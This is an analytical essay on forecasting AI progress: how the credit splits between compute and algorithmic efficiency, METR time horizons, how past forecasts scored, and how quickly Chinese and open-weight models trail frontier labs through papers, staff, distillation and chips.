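Progress from one year to the next depends on how much compute developers buy and how much they get out of it. A forecaster who thinks a law connects compute to results can estimate next year's compute and use the law to predict the results. A forecaster who credits new ideas can't extrapolate this way, because ideas arrive irregularly. This forecaster should expect a jump when somebody finds a better method, and perhaps a stall before the next one.

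### Separating compute from better methods

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a developer needed 6 × 10^24 operations to reach a certain test score last year and needs 10^24 this year, its efficiency has risen sixfold. An OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year.

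Such estimates need a fixed standard, but tests of language models seldom last long enough to be one, because models often go from failing a new test to passing nearly all of it within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by linking tests through the models that took them. If one model took tests A and B, and a later model took B and C, their results on B connect all three. The researchers estimated each model's capability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, fitted so that a model scores about 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They could then compare how much compute it took to reach the same capability in different years. They found that efficiency rose about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but, in their view, broadly consistent with them.

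Gains in compute and gains in efficiency multiply. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of an estimate for leading models that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024. With sixfold gains in efficiency, the developer does as well after a year as it would have done using the old methods and

4 × 6 = 24

times the compute. After two years the figure is 576. Under a power law, equal multiples of compute count as equal steps, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. Better methods then account for log 6 / log 24, or about 56 per cent of the progress. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05 for compute, loss falls by 15 per cent in the year, and the extra compute alone would have cut it by only 7 per cent. If researchers stopped improving their methods, a year's progress would take 2.3 years. If compute stopped growing instead, it would take 1.8.

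Some insiders and close observers give methods a larger share of the credit. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of progress to algorithms, as a guess. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla four years earlier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the main run. A reply there pointed out that the biggest Claude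 models may have used more, since Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" of them.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate a model's compute will underestimate how efficiently its developer used it. If the overestimates have grown over time, efficiency has improved faster than outsiders measure.

He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work.

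### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the improvement to a few changes. The largest were the switches from LSTMs to transformers and from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. Both save a larger fraction of compute in larger models, so frontier developers gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands. For people who train small models, methods improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware.

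This seems to contradict *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found in its statistical fits that changes in the scaling exponents played almost no role. But that 2024 paper tested for a small drift in the exponents every year, so it might have missed one or two abrupt switches.

An experiment on small models gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over those six years, better text raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

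That is far below sixfold. Part of the gap is unrelated to scale, because Ho and colleagues measured finished commercial models, including any gains from training after the main run. But Patel and Han also think that small models miss the main benefit of better recipes, which was to make very large training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable or memory runs out, and much research on architecture has gone into removing these obstacles. Patel and Han also found that most of the gain in small models came from choosing and cleaning text, which few people would call "algorithmic".

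*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains what this does to the usual accounting. Analysts normally assume that

C = A · T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. They measure C and T, and credit whatever growth compute doesn't explain to A. At the opposite extreme, capability might equal whichever of A and T is smaller. Better algorithms would then do nothing until the developer had enough compute to use them. The truth probably lies somewhere between these formulas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented but helpful example, in which a new architecture saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

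So the 56 per cent share in the worked example depends partly on growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, some of the sixfold gain in efficiency would disappear too. Researchers might also miss good ideas, because the ideas that mattered most were about how to use scale. It takes large experiments to see their value, and a saving of 10 per cent in a small one is easy to overlook. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

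### Do efficiency gains follow a law of their own?

If methods improved at a steady rate, forecasters could extrapolate that rate as they do compute, and it would matter much less that people had to think of the improvements. Published estimates of the rate are 1.7-fold a year for image recognition up to 2019, nearly threefold for language models in the 2024 study, and sixfold in the most recent study. These estimates measure different things, so the apparent speed-up may not be real. None shows a slowdown, which the 2020 study suggested would be clear if progress fell to a doubling every five years.

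Efficiency gains look more like Moore's law than like a scaling law, because they depend on continued research. But Moore's law was the sum of a great many improvements by many firms. If two switches account for most of the efficiency gain in language models, the smooth trend is little help in predicting when the next such switch will come.

Recent progress has come in steps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which puts many tests on one scale, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared how well several kinds of curve predicted held-out data and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

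An entry from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) looks at each company separately and points out that the 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor of two. The simplest explanation, nostalgebraist suggests, is that each company got a single boost from large-scale training in reasoning, at different times.

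Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a more dramatic explanation for Anthropic's boost. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic's own models are now speeding up its research, and that the company has probably crossed the threshold it set for this, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Her evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't easily weigh it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Cotra is right, rates of progress from the years when people did nearly all the research are a poor guide to the next few years, and extrapolation will again underestimate progress. Anthropic's boost could instead fade once the company has made full use of the technique, if nostalgebraist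 is right.

### From lower loss to new abilities

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since 2022. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) His argument is close to the discovery view, but the data he published only partly fit it.

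Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so he concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and from other training after the main run. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss can't reflect these gains because it depends only on the main run.

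The flat stretch doesn't contradict the scaling law, because the chart plots loss against release date, not compute. A company that doesn't put more compute into its main training run has no reason to expect a lower loss. The measurements are also open to doubt, since the sample of code is small and the earliest models split text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. But a forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed the most important development of those years.

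It is also hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis.

People have done somewhat better with narrower predictions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the share of certain programming problems it would solve from models with at most a thousandth. The same report described a test on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about a hundred public models and found that several abilities said to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models.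 A year later Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that only 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably.

Multiple-choice tests show one reason for the failures. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 25, 25 and 20 per cent, and gets it wrong if one of them has 40. Loss depends only on the 30 per cent, but the score also depends on how the model divides the other 70 per cent among the wrong answers. Rylan Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that this is what makes such scores hard to predict.

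These results partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute over sudden abilities. Schaeffer's group was right that a finer measure often shows gradual improvement where a coarser one shows a sudden jump, and Wei was right that this gradual trend is difficult to find in advance. Average performance across many tasks is fairly predictable, but performance on a single task often isn't, which is roughly what the quanta theory would lead one to expect. This is inconvenient for forecasting because people usually want to know about a particular task.

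### The length of tasks that models complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure of ability that does not use loss. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

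A simple calculation shows how a modest fall in errors can produce a large rise in the horizon. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model fails each step with probability e, and one failure ruins the whole. The chance of success is (1 − e)^n, which equals one half when

n ≈ 0.69 / e

With an error rate of 1 per cent the horizon is 69 steps, and with half a per cent it is 138. Each time the error rate halves, the horizon doubles, so if the error rate falls by a steady percentage, the length of tasks grows exponentially. This calculation ignores the ability of real models to detect and correct some of their mistakes.

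The growth has been exponential so far, and it has been getting faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review story, put it at four months. Doubling every four months means growing about eightfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when doubling takes 210 days.

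Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough, and since May 2026 it has warned on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable. On the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, models reached three hours in April 2026.

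In November, METR published revised results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covering much longer tasks and some that have no clear right answer. Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, but the models' judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

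In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves changed by more. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore trust the doubling time more than the claim that a model can do twelve-hour tasks.

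*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that every doubling in length adds the same difficulty. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Some of the bends in METR's curve may therefore come from using task length to measure difficulty. The finding also makes the recent pace more impressive, since models have maintained or increased their speed on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster.

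Cotra's extrapolation shows how much depends on where one starts measuring. In January 2026 she extended the historical trend from Opus 4.5's result of five hours, which gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Starting from five hours, a doubling time of seven months gives 18 hours by the end of December and a doubling time of four months gives 48, and the data available in January were not enough to tell which was right.

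### Scoring the forecasts

In 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis* that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. This was a minority opinion, and it was largely right. Models with much the same basic architecture have since gone from writing plausible paragraphs to solving research problems in mathematics. However, size alone didn't produce this progress, as OpenAI's flat loss curve shows. Branwen also gave few checkable dates or numbers.

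Marcus made his best-known forecast two years later, in a March 2022 article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger networks would not achieve reliable understanding and that the field should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. As a forecast of what deep learning could do, this failed badly. Marcus can fairly say that OpenAI later gained little from bigger training runs for almost three years, and that models now use symbols when they write and run ordinary programs as they work. But reinforcement learning, which restarted progress, is a form of deep learning rather than the approach he had recommended. In it, a network practises problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

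More recent forecasts are numerical. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025. In the table, the survey's forecasts come from Epoch AI and the rest from Todd. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Cybench tests hacking skills, OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

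| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey median: OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey median: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
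| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

Nearly all the errors were underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies expected it to be a little faster than it was. Todd reckons that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had found wildly aggressive, and revenue has grown more than it predicted. Forecasters who expected little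 effect on employment or economic growth by now were right.

Todd was more bullish than most, but he did not expect a score of 97 per cent on FrontierMath until 2030, which was more than three years too late. He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between it and the old trend. He also misread gains in test scores. On a logarithmic curve, he writes, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

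A forecaster can allow for this by extrapolating the odds of a right answer, but the result still depends heavily on the starting point. At the end of 2024 the best FrontierMath score was 2 per cent before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24 per cent after. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7 per cent. The odds had risen 34-fold if the starting score was 2 per cent, and another year like that would bring the score to 96 per cent, whereas a start of 24 per cent meant a 2.2-fold rise and a forecast of only 60 per cent. A careful person could have defended either calculation in January 2026, though the first turned out to be nearly right.

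The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that importance by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, because he suspected that solving problems with known answers was different from producing new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

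Extrapolating trends has had clear successes too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who do this had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 he thought it had. Such successes are easy to overrate because people remember the extrapolations that worked, but this crude method has beaten most expert judgment over these two years.

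### Does accurate extrapolation support the discovery view?

How much a successful forecast supports the discovery view depends on what the forecaster extrapolated. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with ten thousand times less compute. That prediction relied on a relation between compute and loss, and investors' enthusiasm could not have made it come true. Successes of this kind support the discovery view directly. Time horizons and test scores by a certain year also depend on continued spending and research, so a correct forecast of them mostly shows that both continued. Chipmakers' roadmaps were accurate for the same reason.

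The forecasts that gave dates weren't especially accurate. They predicted slower progress than occurred, and their errors were largest when a new technique arrived. Supporters of the invention view had predicted this unevenness, which is some evidence for their view. The more pessimistic among them had also predicted a stall, but abilities have not stalled so far. When progress in OpenAI's main training runs almost stopped, reasoning became the main source of progress, and in 2026 the loss started falling again, faster than before. Continued progress of this kind is consistent with both views.

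The timing of the two speed-ups is a little more informative. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace, and Anthropic did the same more than a year later. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the gain came from the technique and not from anything special about OpenAI, as we would expect on the discovery view. Anthropic's speed-up doesn't count as an independent discovery, though, because by then everyone knew that OpenAI's reasoning models worked.

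To test whether better methods depend on growing compute, developers would have to hold their compute constant for several years while continuing their research. The 2026 Claude models come closest to such a test, since they kept improving while most of them stayed under 10^26 operations. Their improvement suggests that, if compute stopped growing, progress would slow by less than the compute curve alone implies. However, Anthropic's researchers were not short of compute for their experiments, and nobody outside the company knows how many of their ideas they could have found without it.

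## How fast the ability to build advanced AI spreads

When OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the field learned that day that such models work. Other companies took months to build their own, and businesses are still working out how to use them. "Diffusion" can mean the spread of knowledge that a method works, of the ability to build a leading model, or of AI use across the economy. The discovery and invention views lead to different predictions about each.

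| What spreads | Discovery view | Invention view |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a method works | Others would have found out for themselves before long, so the news only brings the date forward. | Others might not have looked for many years, so the first success matters a great deal. |
| The ability to build a leading model | Groups with enough compute catch up by their own routes, even when they cannot copy. | Groups catch up by copying, hiring and buying, and fall behind when someone cuts them off. |
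| Use across the economy | No firm prediction, since a fact of nature can wait decades for its uses. | Slow and uneven, because firms, laws and habits have to change first. |

On either view, rivals should follow quickly once the news is out. The two views differ on how long rivals would have taken without that news. Nobody can observe this, but a simple model shows what sort of evidence would help estimate it.

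### How long the second group takes

Suppose five groups work in the same field, and each has a 0.2 chance per year of finding a certain method. (All the numbers in this model are illustrative.) After one group succeeds, four are left, and the mean wait for the next success is

1 / (4 × 0.2) = 1.25 years

If each group's chance is only 0.02, the mean wait is 12.5 years.

The chance might be lower because most researchers think the method hopeless and give it a tenth of their effort. A group that worked on it full time might have a 0.2 chance of success per year, which drops to 0.02 at a tenth of the effort. Suppose somebody then announces that the method works, without revealing how, and the other four groups switch to it full time. The mean wait until one of them succeeds falls from 12.5 years to 1.25. If a published paper or a new colleague then raises each group's rate to one success per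 year, the wait falls to three months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had run within about two seconds of four minutes in 1952, so he might have broken four minutes without Bannister's example. Short lags in AI are ambiguous in the same way, because in the model, followers who have both the news of a result and the paper describing it catch up after about three months, whether they would otherwise have taken one year or twelve.

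A second success by a group that had not heard of the first would be much better evidence. The chance of one within a year is 55 per cent if each group's rate is 0.2 and 8 per cent if it is 0.02, so seeing one would favour the higher rate by about seven to one.

The model leaves out two things that lengthen the wait. Groups can all overlook the same idea, as the researchers who missed backpropagation did. Even a group that knows exactly what to do needs time to do it. Epoch AI gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leader moves further ahead.

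### Catching up with the first reasoning model

OpenAI said it had trained its first reasoning model, o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. It kept the details secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's first release, and the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's first release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model the same day. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

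DeepSeek and Moonshot described much the same method. Each gave its model problems with answers that a program could check, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 needed something more elaborate, such as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. DeepSeek reported that it had tried this without success, and Moonshot did not use it. Two companies with the same hint found much the same simple method, which suggests that it was easy to find for anyone who looked in the right place.

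Like Landy, DeepSeek may already have been close when someone else got there first. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 and applied it to mathematics problems. This makes it more likely that someone else would have built a reasoning model within a year or two if OpenAI had not. It is weaker evidence about deep learning as a whole, since DeepSeek started from a transformer much like everyone else's.

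Like reasoning models, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was hard to copy from the public information. Yet Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months.

### Measured lags

Testers measure a model's lag by finding when a leading model first performed as well. The result depends heavily on the test. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that it matched a model 3.4 months older on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put it four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it similar overall to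 GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

Other estimates cover more models and a longer period. Several of them come from the data summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Models that trail | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
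| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

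*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The gap may look smaller on public benchmarks because developers can train for them, on purpose or by accident.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a good example. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 appeared only ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had tested its hacking directly. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack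 on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. It also failed to run arbitrary code through any of 41 real software flaws, while the best models succeeded on about 20.

By December the gap looked wider still. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's commentary on why American models are ahead again, reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The Chinese model ranked twelfth, down from fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October, adding harder engineering and science tasks and more private questions. Much of the fall was therefore due to the new test, though 祁 thinks it is fairer because it measures the long, difficult work people now want from AI.

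The lag also rises and falls. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes a cycle in which one leader jumps ahead and others work out how it did so and close the gap. DeepSeek went through the catch-up phase in a month. yaroslavvb's measure puts open models furthest behind, by almost ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses a different measure, puts them closest to the leaders the following month, when DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by giving V3 further training in reasoning. Since one missing technique made so much difference, most of the earlier lag can't have come from a lack of basic ability to train large models.

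All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a leader is 8 points ahead and gained those points in four months, while the follower gains one point a month. The backward-looking gap is four months, but the forward-looking gap is eight. If leaders are speeding up, the usual estimates make followers look closer than they are.

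### The same theorems in the same month

Leading companies can be much closer together than that. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with its size. Within days, Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP question had been open since the late 1970s.

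As mathematics, these look like the multiple discoveries that Merton collected. Anthropic's date of 16 October is ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted Anthropic's search. The same-day release in November is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because a company with a proof ready can publish it as soon as a rival does.

The two companies' models had clearly reached about the same level at about the same time. This shows that both companies could build such models, but not that they invented them independently. Both companies build on the same line of research, and Anthropic's founders, including Kaplan, came from OpenAI.

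### How followers learn from leaders

Reading published papers is the easiest way to learn from a rival. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 along with the model's parameters, and Epoch AI observes that the richest companies still follow the academic literature. Copying is as easy for them as it is for their poorer rivals. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found well-known American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models while American companies were accusing Chinese ones of copying.

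Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out. They move both to and from the leading labs, but higher pay attracts them to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

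A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which the industry loosely calls distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, so distillation does not transfer all of R1's ability to a very small model. The method needs little text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

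Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Its data allow a rough check. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as many operations as Moonshot, 6.6 × 10^25 compared with 5.8 × 10^24. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, better methods would account for a factor of about 2.3 over those months. Distillation could explain the remaining factor of about five, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Good engineering at Moonshot could also explain it, or a mistake in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

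Shared suppliers are another common cause. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers. Google designs its own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both companies' chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list several things that Chinese developers get from the United States: smuggled chips, ready-made practice tasks for reinforcement learning, returning staff, stolen secrets and the outputs of American models. They separate these from China's own chips, researchers and data.

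None of these channels depends on a law of nature. Short lags are to be expected in an industry with open papers, mobile staff, common suppliers and products that rivals can query at length. The iPhone was an engineering invention, and the first touchscreen phone with Google's Android software went on sale only 16 months after it.

A better test of the followers' independence is what happens to them when a channel closes. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes an unnamed person who says this is partly why Z.ai missed its November date for its GLM-5.5 model. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it also loses the computing power it rents abroad. We would expect delays like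 these if deep learning is an engineering invention.

Z.ai nevertheless released GLM-5.4 that November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times the size. If outside tests confirm this, a company that could no longer copy as freely found its own way to make progress within months, as the discovery view predicts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is an earlier example of a follower finding its own method. The followers seem to depend on copying for their speed but to be fairly capable of continuing without it. The blocks are too recent to show how much slower they would be.

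### What does not spread easily

Knowledge moves between companies in months, but chips and power stations take longer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site, which cost about $6.4 billion, at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies somewhat more than a million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the Chinese site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

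China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, and Huawei's best ones do less work for the power they use. One cause is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese developers can make up some of this by renting chips abroad, smuggling them or buying from other Chinese makers. Epoch AI reports that they prefer Western chips anyway, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

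One site is not a country, and a better measure of the disadvantage might be what companies spend. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The growth rates from the previous section give a rough idea of what that costs a follower in time. If a leading developer's compute and efficiency together grow 24-fold a year, a tenfold gap is worth

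log 10 / log 24 ≈ 0.72 years

or about nine months. A company that knew everything the leaders knew but had a tenth of their compute would trail by that much, and if distillation saved it a factor of three, it would trail by between four and five months. The measured lags are mostly between four and eight. This agreement shouldn't be taken too seriously, because every input is uncertain, but it does suggest that the followers are held back more by a lack of compute than by a lack of ideas.

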